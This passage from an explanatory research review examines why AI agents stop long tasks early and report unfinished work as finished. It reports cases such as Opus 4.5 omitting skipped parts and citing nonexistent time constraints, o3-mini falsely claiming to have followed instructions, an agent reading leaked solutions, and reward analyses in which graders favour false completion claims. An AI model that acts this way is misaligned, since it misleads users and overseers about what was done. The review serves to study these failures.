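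The researchers also collected the estimates too late to show what the model expected before it started. They showed the model its finished solution and asked for a token count of the final answer, excluding the reasoning, so the estimates measure how well it judges the length of an existing text. A model that gives up leaves a shorter text to judge, which could have caused the error in the estimate.

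Because the method relies on what models write, it counts a failure as a lack of ability when a model quits without mentioning length. The judges also wrongly flagged 21.2% of the traces that contained no such mention and missed 20.0% of those that did, measured against the consensus of three people on 50 reasoning traces. The three people agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

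Some of the refusals may also have been correct. The researchers estimated that each move takes Claude models about 25 tokens, so the 12-disk solution would take about 102,000, well over the 64,000 that these models could write. Sonnet 4.5 still solved 2% of the 12-disk problems, which suggests that the estimate is somewhat too high. A 10-disk solution, at about 26,000 tokens, would have fit easily.

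In a second task, the models had to find the shortest path through a grid with obstacles. Flagged attempts were again less accurate, but correct flagged attempts were shorter than unflagged ones. The extra length in the Tower of Hanoi results may therefore be specific to that puzzle.

There is still good evidence that some models decline to give long but feasible answers and cite length as the reason. This is early stopping rather than misreported completion, because the models openly explain it.

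### Training the refusals away

Igbinedion and colleagues then tested whether training could change the behaviour. They collected correct solutions from several models, removed those with flagged reasoning, and trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to imitate the reasoning in the rest. In one test, they trained the model only on puzzles with even numbers of disks and evaluated it on odd numbers. The share of flagged attempts fell from 28% to 12% with five disks and from 63% to 34% with seven.

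As a control, they trained another copy on the same amount of data without removing the flagged solutions. The accuracy of the three versions was:

| Test | Original model | Trained on unflagged solutions | Trained on all correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| 5 × 5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
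| 7 × 7 grid | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Each level had 30 problems. The model trained with the flagged reasoning removed solved two more than the original model at five disks and one more at seven. At five disks, it also solved 11 more than the control, which is the best evidence that removing the flagged reasoning mattered. On the 5 × 5 grid, which neither version saw in training, the control made most of the same gain, so the benefit there seems to come mainly from practice on correct solutions.

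The trained model also reasoned for longer before failing, up to 38,000 tokens. The extra reasoning is useful if it sometimes leads to a solution, but it is wasted on problems the model can't solve.

### Experiments that vary what the agent knows

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how knowing the budget affects agents that repair short faulty programs. It holds the task and the real limit fixed and changes only what the agents are told. In the main experiment, an open model with 30 billion parameters attempted each of 136 repairs four times under each of five conditions. The sentence that told the agent its budget gave a total of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two tries. A placebo sentence of similar length said only that the task belonged to a batch of evaluations.

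| Limit enforced | Added sentence | Repairs solved | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| No | Budget | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 630 |
| Yes | Neutral | 60.7% | 602 |
| Yes | Budget | 57.9% | 609 |

The enforced limit caused nearly all of the drop in success rate, and knowing the budget lowered it only slightly, if at all. Under that limit, the success rate was 2.8 points lower with the budget sentence than with the neutral one (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). Under a tighter limit, it was 4.2 points lower (−8.1 to −0.2). A countdown after every turn made almost no difference, with 58.0% of tasks solved compared with 58.7% for a neutral line.

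The neutral sentence matters for interpreting other experiments. Without it, the budget sentence would have appeared to help, since 57.9% is higher than the 53.5% with no added sentence.

The second row comes closest to Cognition's situation, because those agents were told of a budget far smaller than the number of tokens they could actually use. They used 8% fewer tokens and solved slightly more repairs, the opposite of what context anxiety predicts. But the harness gave them little chance to stop early. It kept prompting them for new programs until one passed every test or the run hit a limit, and an agent could quit only by replying three times without code. The result also comes from a small model on short tasks, not from an agent that decides for itself when a large review is complete.

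Agents that can choose when to stop often do so with most of their budget unused. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested web-search agents with separate limits on searches and on opened pages. On BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100. Even with the higher limit, it answered only 12.6% of the questions correctly. According to the researchers, the agent stopped early, with room left in its context window, because it believed that it had a good enough answer or was stuck.

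They then added a tracker that showed used and remaining calls after every tool result. Accuracy rose from 12.6% to 14.6%, and the two other models they tested also improved. With a limit of only 10 calls per tool, the agent with the tracker reached 12.8%, about the same as the agent without it at a limit of 100. A visible budget can thus encourage an agent to use its resources as well as save them. However, the tracker also gave advice on how to use the budget, and the experiment did not compare it with a neutral message, so the displayed numbers may not account for the whole gain.

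A more elaborate version also checked each proposed answer against the question and decided, based on the remaining budget, whether to continue, change direction or start again. It raised accuracy to 24.6%. Part of that gain came from further attempts after the system had accepted an answer. When it stopped at the first accepted answer, it scored 18.7%, and also removing the check lowered the score to 15.4%.

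Stated budgets do not reliably make agents cautious either. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto et al., 2026) asked ten models to label millions of items, such as product listings, within 5 million tokens. That budget was far too small for the model to read every item itself, so the agent had to build a method that used fewer tokens. It could check its remaining tokens and time at any time. Of 60 runs, 21 used up the token budget, and eight of those had not delivered the required file. One agent noted that it should monitor the budget, then launched a script that soon used it up.

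The other 39 runs ended when the agent declared the task complete. In one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the input file and saw its first 49 lines, with a warning that more followed. It concluded that there were only 49 items, answered those and stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. The agent stopped prematurely because it had misjudged the size of the task, not its budget.

Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs that had exhausted their budgets, with the same stated budget but no cut-off. Some results improved greatly. Opus 5's average score at detecting AI-written text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.713 to 0.929. Since the stated budget was the same both times, the cut-off had caused those agents' lower scores.

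### Signs of token shortage inside a model

The blog post *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* describes research that Anthropic published in April 2026. The researchers identified patterns of activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. One of these, which they called "desperate", becomes active when the model recognizes that it is using up its token budget. When the researchers amplified this pattern, the model wrote broken code, took shortcuts and tried to cheat on programming tasks. It could do this without presenting its work any differently.

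This is the closest link here between token shortage and concealed shortcuts. But amplifying a pattern shows only what it can cause at that strength, and an ordinary shortage may activate it too weakly to change what the agent does or reports.

The post then reports a small test of 250 requests to Sonnet 4.5. When the instructions gave an unenforced budget of about 500 tokens, the model planned more briefly than it did with no budget, but it got every task right in both cases. A hidden limit of 250 tokens cut off 82% of its answers, and 44% of the runs were wrong with no sign of strain in the wording. The model did not know about this limit, so the 44% figure is not evidence of concealment.

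Long conversations hurt performance more than the stated budget did. After 15 earlier exchanges, the model met the requirements in only 10% of runs on one task, which was to write code from a specification. It often wrote the required tests as prose instead of runnable code and did not mention the change. The context window still had plenty of room, so conversation length may affect performance even when space is not short. Each condition had only five or ten runs per task, and a program scored them by matching patterns in the text.

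### Newer models

Anthropic found that the behaviour had disappeared in Opus 4.5, but this may not hold for later models. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, a study done at NVIDIA, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agents answered questions about US federal finances by searching a large set of documents. They could see how full their context was and compact their history whenever they chose. The researchers shrank the context window to imitate longer tasks.

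When warned that a 64,000-token context window was nearly full, most models compacted their history and continued, while Opus 5.5 mostly acknowledged the warning and gave its answer. Across all window sizes, Opus 5.5 compacted in 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the others. Opus 5.5 does not receive Anthropic's automatic notices, so developers may see this behaviour only if their harness sends its own warnings.

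The warning was accurate, unlike the belief that Cognition described. But the agent could continue, so any answer it gave before finishing the research was a premature stop. In small windows, Opus 5.5 scored lower when it managed its own context than when the harness compacted automatically, which is consistent with premature stopping. By contrast, GPT-6.1 Sol benefited from managing its own context. With a window of 32,000 tokens, it scored 56% when it did so and 21% when the harness did.

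Devoto and colleagues use "context anxiety" differently, to mean compacting while the context window still has plenty of room. They normally told agents to wait until the window was 85% full. Without that instruction, in a 128,000-token window, Kimi K3 typically first compacted at 29% full and Opus 5.5 at 16%. When left to decide for themselves in windows of that size or larger, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower than when the harness did the compacting. GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss.

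The researchers suggest that Kimi may compact early because its developers penalized overly long attempts during training. They did not test this, and the other models' training is unknown. They also did not compare the agents' answers with their trajectories, so the experiment does not show whether Opus 5.5 told users about research it had skipped.

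## Effort settings, brevity instructions and early stopping in everyday use

Most people who use an agent never give it a token budget. They choose an effort level, or keep the one the developer chose, and the model decides how much work that level calls for. When a developer changes the default, the agent may work less thoroughly for everyone who uses it.

### What an effort setting changes

Anthropic's *Effort* lists up to five effort levels for Claude models: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The level affects everything the model writes, including its reasoning, tool calls and replies. At lower levels, models tend to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations into one, start without describing a plan, and confirm completion briefly. At higher levels, they make more calls and may summarize their changes in detail.

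Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, the model still reasons about hard problems, but less than it would at high effort. If an agent at low effort stops before reaching an enforced limit, it has treated its work as sufficient.

A model set to low effort can stop too soon. Anthropic warns that Haiku 5.5, a small model for fast, high-volume work, is more likely to skip searches or checks, or to stop early, at low effort when its instructions are long. For Opus 4.7, it recommends low effort only for short, well-defined tasks, with a checklist if the task has several parts. Its guide for ordinary users lists long work that "wraps up before it's finished" as a sign of too little effort. Anthropic has little reason to invent faults in its own products, but it doesn't report how often they occur.

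Readers may not be able to tell how much work an agent did from the length of its final report. On Fable 5.2, the effort setting barely changes the length of replies, and on Opus 5, lowering it does not reliably shorten them. An agent at low effort could read half as many files and still write a report of the same length.

### Tests at different effort levels

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the same tasks at different effort levels. Two of their four benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (changes to large software projects), used agents.

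Higher effort made runs longer even when the extra work was unnecessary. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, as effort rose, the average run grew from 14.7 to 28.4 model calls and its cost from $0.27 to $1.24. The shorter runs had solved the same tasks, so they had not stopped prematurely. Coding agents can also stop too late, continuing for many steps after reaching a correct solution, as *Termination Lag* (2026) describes.

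A small test in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) had a similar result. Claude Opus 5 took 9 turns at low effort and 18 at medium to build the core of a business-management system, and earned full marks both times. The researchers point out that the task was too easy to show whether more effort improves the work.

Effort affects checking more clearly. Sun and colleagues used a model to label the steps in a sample of trajectories. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both the lowest and highest effort levels compared, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3, but on tasks it failed at both levels, it rose only from 4.3 to 5.5. An agent that checks less has weaker grounds for reporting that its work is correct, even if it has attempted every part of the task.

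More checking does not guarantee an accurate report. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement. The output failed the external test on that requirement, while the low-effort run passed. The agent had probably made a mistake in its check rather than claimed a check it never ran.

Part of the apparent benefit of high effort came from looking up answers. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks left the official solution in the project's history, and GPT-5.6-sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

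Less reasoning also doesn't always mean a shorter run. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 5.4 model calls at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning switched off. Raising effort can also reduce the number of tasks solved. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high. Because each agent task ran only once per level, some of these reversals are probably due to chance.

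Other decisions about what work to do hardly depend on effort. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 mini would leave code alone when the reported bug did not exist. The model left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at the highest setting, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the instructions had a larger effect.

These comparisons measure success, cost, steps and checks, but not how often an agent at each level stops with work unfinished or how often it then reports the work as complete.

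### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that users experienced as a decline in quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates:

| Start | Change | Models | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default effort of medium instead of high | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 7 April |
| 26 March | Bug that repeatedly erased earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 10 April |
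| 16 April | Word limits in the standing instructions | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 20 April |

The episode is a natural experiment of sorts, since people went on using the same models while the software around them changed.

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. It then restored high effort as the default and set Opus 4.7 to xhigh.

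The bug came from an attempt to save money and time. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but it also cleared the reasoning on every later turn. The agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Like a poor summary after compaction, this could make the final report inaccurate without making the agent more inclined to stop early.

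Anthropic added the word limits because Opus 4.7 tended to write too much. The limits were 25 words for text between tool calls and 100 for final replies, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing individual lines from the instructions to measure each one's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits.

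This is the best-controlled result of the episode because it compares the same models with different instructions. But it comes from one evaluation among several, and Anthropic does not say which errors became more common. The agents may have done less work, or they may have planned worse because they could write so little between steps. A 100-word limit also leaves little room to list unread files or failed tests, so it could cause agents to misreport their work by omission, though Anthropic did not report testing this.

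Brevity instructions can ask for short answers without setting a numeric limit. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic suggests asking for "concise, focused responses" and showing the model examples of the right length. Such wording leaves the model to decide what the user needs to know, including whether to mention unfinished work.

The complaints are poor evidence about any one change because each change reached different users at different times, and the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems.

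### Stella Laurenzo's logs

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, had more detailed evidence. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the user's computer. Her analysis covered 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning, according to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026). The website vibecodehq gives her figures for how much the agent investigated before it changed anything:

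| Period in 2026 | File reads per edit | Research actions per change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 8 March to 23 March | 2.0 | 2.8 |

During the decline, one edit in three was to a file that the agent had not recently read.

The analysis also used a script that searched the agent's messages for phrases suggesting it was avoiding work, such as "not caused by my changes" and "pre-existing issue", and made the agent continue when it found one. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that flagged cases of early stopping, blame-shifting and unnecessary requests for permission rose from zero in early March to about ten a day after 8 March. The script recorded 173 in all.

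Because the script matched phrases, it could flag a legitimate statement, such as a correct report that a bug was already there. The daily count would also rise if the team ran more sessions. The count of zero in early March is informative only if someone applied the same script to the earlier sessions.

PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports another complaint from Laurenzo, that Claude said it had completed tasks when it had not. The count of flagged phrases does not measure these false claims, because an agent that asks for permission to continue has told the user that work remains, and one that stops halfway and announces success may not use any of the phrases. The logs are evidence of early stopping and thinner research, but they don't show how often the final reports were false.

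### Boris Cherny's reply and the order of events

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, disputed part of the analysis. Laurenzo had linked the decline to a change that removed the model's reasoning from the transcripts, but Cherny replied that this change hid the reasoning without reducing it. He pointed to two other changes. In February, Opus 4.6 had introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn. In March, Anthropic had lowered the default effort, and he advised users who wanted more reasoning to set it back to high.

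According to Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026), Cherny said that the lower default was a response to complaints about token use and that a pop-up had announced it. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that many users suspected Anthropic was short of computing capacity, which the company denied.

The lower default does not explain Laurenzo's logs well. She replied that her team had already been using max effort and that it had not helped. *The Claude Code Nerf* describes the logged sessions as running at max effort, and if so, the new default did not apply to them. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, told followers on X that Claude Code was sloppy and ignored instructions at max effort.

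The dates are also a problem, because most of the fall in file reading appears in the period from 13 February to 7 March, and Anthropic lowered the default only on 4 March. If the agent had kept reading 6.6 files per edit until 3 March and then read none for the last four days, the average for the period would still have been about 5.5, assuming the same number of edits each day. The actual average was 2.8, so much of the decline must have started earlier.

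The other two changes Anthropic identified came even later. The figures for file reading end on 23 March, but the bug appeared on 26 March and the word limits on 16 April, so neither can have caused the decline in the table.

Adaptive thinking fits the dates better. *The Claude Code Nerf* dates its introduction to 9 February, four days before the second period began, and Cherny later acknowledged that it gave some turns no reasoning. But Anthropic also released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code that month. If Laurenzo's team switched models then, it is impossible to tell from the logs which effects came from adaptive thinking and which from other differences between the models.

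Laurenzo described the team's workload as very consistent and highly complex. The consistency makes it less likely that a change in tasks caused the decline, but a team running long sessions on difficult engineering may see problems that most users don't. Claude also wrote the published analysis, so it may contain errors in counting or interpretation, although Cherny disputed the meaning of the hidden reasoning and not the number of file reads.

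The logs make a real change in one team's agents likely. They do not show that lower effort caused it.

### Ryan Greenblatt's observations

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives a more direct account of false completion in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which Redwood published in April 2026. He describes months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then claimed to have finished. Its reports often listed everything it had done, sometimes with checkmarks, and omitted or played down what was missing.

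In one case, Greenblatt asked the agent to reproduce a research paper and try some further experiments, and told it to work autonomously and thoroughly. It skipped substantial parts and did not mention this in its report. In another, he asked it to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can switch between tasks while it waits. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. When Greenblatt asked whether it had really made the conversion, it said it had not.

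The timing suggests a connection with the context window. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context, and sometimes earlier. Opus 4.6 left less undone, and when it did stop early, it tended to do so at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens in a window of one million. A nearly full window cannot directly explain stops that early, but the length of the run or a habit learned with smaller windows might explain them.

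Anthropic, by contrast, had found in one of its own harnesses that Opus 4.5 no longer stopped early. Both accounts can be right, because Greenblatt gave his agents unusually hard and open-ended tasks, often in a system that ran many agents without supervision. He expects these problems to be much rarer when a person works closely with an agent on ordinary programming.

Greenblatt also saw the agents cite limits that did not exist. When a second agent reviewed the work and pointed out a missing part, the first sometimes answered that it had "time constraints". When asked about this, it agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. Greenblatt gives this admission little weight, since the model probably has no better access to its own motives than another AI reading the transcript would.

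Real limits caused a similar problem. When Greenblatt gave agents a budget, he found that "they use this as an excuse to exit early", so he recommends setting budgets higher than one would otherwise want. He also avoids wording that suggests hurry. Stated budgets had little effect in Nabi and colleagues' experiment, but their harness made quitting difficult, while Greenblatt's agents could decide that a vague task was complete. Greenblatt did not run the same tasks with and without a budget, so we know what the agents wrote when they stopped, but not whether they would have continued without one.

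### Greenblatt's explanation and forecast

Greenblatt suspects that training gave the models an incentive to finish early. A length penalty could have done this, as could a training harness that handled compaction badly, if attempts that outgrew the context window were cut off and failed. Both explanations are consistent with the training experiments described earlier, especially the web agents that learned to stop prematurely under a 5-step limit. But he observed the finished models from outside Anthropic and could not vary how they were trained.

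He explains the misleading reports differently. The parts that Opus 4.5 skipped were usually harder, more likely to go visibly wrong and difficult for a program to check. He tentatively guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded attempts that left out such parts without saying so. If so, length penalties would help explain why the agent stops early, and weak grading would explain why it conceals what it skipped.

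Which parts an agent skips does not show whether a length penalty caused the skipping, because a length penalty also discourages work on hard parts. It is harder to explain by a length penalty why an agent would hide the omission, since admitting that a part is missing takes only a sentence.

In April 2026, Greenblatt put the chance at about 70% that within a year the problem would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models. He put the chance that it would almost disappear at about 45%. Both forecasts apply to tasks that are as hard for future models as his tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He was more confident that early stopping would improve than that overselling would, and he expected similar problems to persist on work that even experts find hard to judge.

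Early stopping still occurred in December 2026. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists it among the behaviours developers may need to adjust for when moving from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's guide to the larger Fable 5, as copied on the site jc-aiwiki, warns that far into a long session the model occasionally promises to do something and then ends its turn without doing it. The guide also advises developers not to show the model how many tokens remain.

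## Why an unfinished task is reported as finished

An agent that stops early still has to write a final report. Claiming to have read all 221 files takes about as many tokens as admitting to having read only 175, and listing the 46 unread files would add only a few hundred. At a penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens, 500 extra tokens reduce the reward by 0.005. A length penalty can therefore train an agent to stop, but it hardly favours a false report over an honest one. A grader that cannot detect the false claim will score it higher, because the honest report reveals a fault that the grader would otherwise miss.

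### Finish, claim or disclose

Suppose an agent has spent 20,000 tokens on a task. It can finish the work, which brings the total to 60,000 tokens and earns an average score of 0.95. It can stop and falsely claim to have finished, which earns 0.7 because the grader usually accepts the claim. Or it can stop and disclose what is missing, which earns 0.3. If the length penalty subtracts 0.01 per thousand tokens from each score, finishing is worth 0.95 − 0.01 × 60 = 0.35.

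Now compare this grader with one that checks the work and gives a false claim only 0.1:

| Grader | Penalty per thousand tokens | Finish | Stop and claim | Stop and disclose | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes most claims | None | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Finishing |
| Believes most claims | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.10 | False claim |
| Checks the work | 0.01 | 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.10 | Finishing |
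| Checks the work | 0.02 | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.10 | Disclosure |

With no penalty, finishing gives the agent the highest payoff, even though the grader is easy to fool. A false claim of completion has a higher payoff than finishing (0.7 − 20γ versus 0.95 − 60γ) only when the penalty γ exceeds 0.00625. But the false claim's payoff is 0.4 higher than that of disclosure at any penalty, because both reports come after the same amount of work.

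With checking, an agent that stops early does better to admit the task is unfinished than to report it as finished. A heavy penalty can still make the agent stop, because above 0.01625, stopping and admitting it does better than finishing the task.

Applying the length penalty only to accepted attempts does not remove the problem. If the scores are the chances that the grader accepts the work, the second row becomes 0.38 for finishing, 0.56 for the false claim and 0.24 for disclosure, so the false claim still scores highest.

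The scores are invented. Real graders may score disclosure higher, and they may also be more likely to accept a false claim. If the grader gave the false claim 0.95, the same as finished work, any length penalty would make the false claim the highest-scoring choice.

### Evaluators who see part of the work

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback when evaluators see only part of what happened, such as a log file. People compare pairs of attempts, and the training reward comes from their choices. In the analysis, the evaluator forms a belief about the unseen part and prefers the attempt that seems better under that belief. Training then maximizes how good the attempts look on average (J_obs), which may differ from how good they are (J).

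An evaluator can overestimate some attempts and underestimate others. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose that training produces an agent that looks as good as possible, but the best agent looks worse. The trained agent then has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best agent, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. Its overestimation (E⁺) must be higher, its underestimation (E⁻) must be lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call the rise in overestimation deceptive inflation. They call the fall in underestimation overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to make its good work visible. Their theorem states that such an agent must show at least one of the two if the same events always produce the same observations.

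In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics software and an evaluator reads the log. The agent can skip the second of two packages, try to install it normally, or try with error messages switched off. If the log doesn't mention the package, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. An evaluator who rarely suspects a hidden failure will prefer this log to one that shows an error, so training will teach the agent to switch the messages off. In simulations, the agent changed its behaviour at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

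An evaluator can be too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and a suspicious evaluator assumes the agent skipped it. The agent learns to produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. An agent that pads its final report with evidence of routine work may be responding to the same incentive.

Lang and colleagues also gave the training procedure an accurate account of what the evaluator could not see. This correction produced the best behaviour in three of four tests where ordinary training went wrong. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors because the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information to show that hiding them was worse.

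The analysis leaves out final reports. It assumes that what the evaluator sees depends on the state of the computer and not directly on what the agent does. The researchers mention a further problem, in which an agent falsely assures a client that investments are growing. A false report probably makes matters worse, since an agent can write one without changing anything on the computer.

### More convincing without being more correct

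Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on human evaluators. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They paid 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests.

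The researchers used two rewards for the questions. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. For programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators usually write only two or three simple ones.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
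|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. But those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote.

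When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. The imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seems to have caused most of the effect.

The experiment used small models that are now old, and they wrote single answers instead of working through long tasks. Evaluators judged whether an answer was right, not whether the model had done the work it described. The experiment shows that training can make bad work more persuasive, but it doesn't show that training makes agents lie about unfinished work.

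### Paying for claims that nobody checks

In the more recent *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested how large the reward for an unchecked claim can be before a model stops being honest. They trained small models to judge whether a program is correct. The model can call a program faulty and supply an input that makes it fail, which a checker can confirm. It can also call the program correct, and it gets the reward for that answer without a check.

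On a faulty program, the answer "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r, but only if the input works, which happens with probability p. The honest attempt pays more on average if

pr > b

Before this training, one of the models found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts. If a confirmed fault receives a reward of 1, the rule predicts that the model will stay honest as long as the reward for bluffing is below 0.735.

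The researchers tested the rule on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". In all seven settings, honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run in which honest attempts earned more reward than the bluff. When the bluff earned more, honesty collapsed unless the model became good enough at honest attempts before bluffs replaced them. For comparison, the researchers rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start but nothing extra for improvement. Honesty then collapsed in every run in which the bluff earned more.

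Rewarding honest attempts too heavily also caused errors. When their average reward was three times that of the bluff, both code models called about half of the correct programs faulty. An agent rewarded too heavily for admitting gaps might likewise report gaps that do not exist.

The reward did not depend on length, so rewarding unchecked claims was enough to produce false ones. But the researchers deliberately rewarded such claims, and a one-word verdict on a program is much simpler than a report on a long task.

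### Explanations of o3's false claims

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes described actions it had not taken, said it had completed tasks when it had not, or invented past experiences. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5 gives two possible sources of such deception. A model may learn some of it from deceptive text in its original training data. Reinforcement learning can add more if the model learns to sound overconfident or trick fallible graders, because successful tricks earn a high reward even when the model's own reasoning shows it is unsure.

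OpenAI's explanation deserves some weight because the company knows how it trained o3. However, the explanation describes what models may learn, and OpenAI reports no experiment that varied the grader. OpenAI later rewarded GPT-5 for admitting failure, and deception fell. That result fits the explanation but would also fit others. *OpenAI's o3*, from the outside publication Interconnects, offers the more specific guess that training may have occasionally rewarded an invented tool call as if it were real.

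Halstead and Westover describe a choice similar to the one in the table above. They asked o3-mini, a smaller model, to work through a factoring program without skipping any steps, then say whether it had skipped any. The number to factor was 6,340,427, which is 1,861 × 3,407. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model guessed from a few checks that the number was prime, recognized that it had skipped steps, and decided to say that it had not.

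At that point the model could start again, admit the shortcut or falsely claim to have followed the instructions. Halstead and Westover argue that training favoured the false claim. In a stage that OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, a reward model scores the answer against written rules without seeing the reasoning, so it cannot detect whether the model followed the method. A false claim about the method still gets a low reward if the answer is wrong. This may explain why o3-mini made the claim less often when the researchers removed a comment suggesting that the number was prime.

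They also compared two earlier models, because they understood that o1-preview had skipped this stage of reinforcement learning and o1 had not. Each model received five versions of the request about 30 times:

| Model | Admitted skipping steps | Falsely claimed to have followed the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 60 | 61 |
| o1 | 3 | 123 |

In the remaining runs, the model made neither statement or the run failed for technical reasons. The difference is large, although the post's text gives lower percentages for both models than these counts do. The models may also have differed in other training, so the comparison cannot show that this stage caused the change. And o1-preview often made false claims, which suggests that blind grading in this stage was not their only source.

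### Acting on beliefs about the grader

An agent can learn behaviour that a grader rewards without having any representation of the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term reward-seeking more narrowly, to mean how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This dependence is hard to observe, because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developer whenever the grader and developer favour the same action.

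The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards task completion and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. The documents described only what was rewarded, not how any AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognized such a statement as a test.

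They then gave each copy a coding task in which it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor. They did this with two checkpoints, or saved versions, from the training of o3:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

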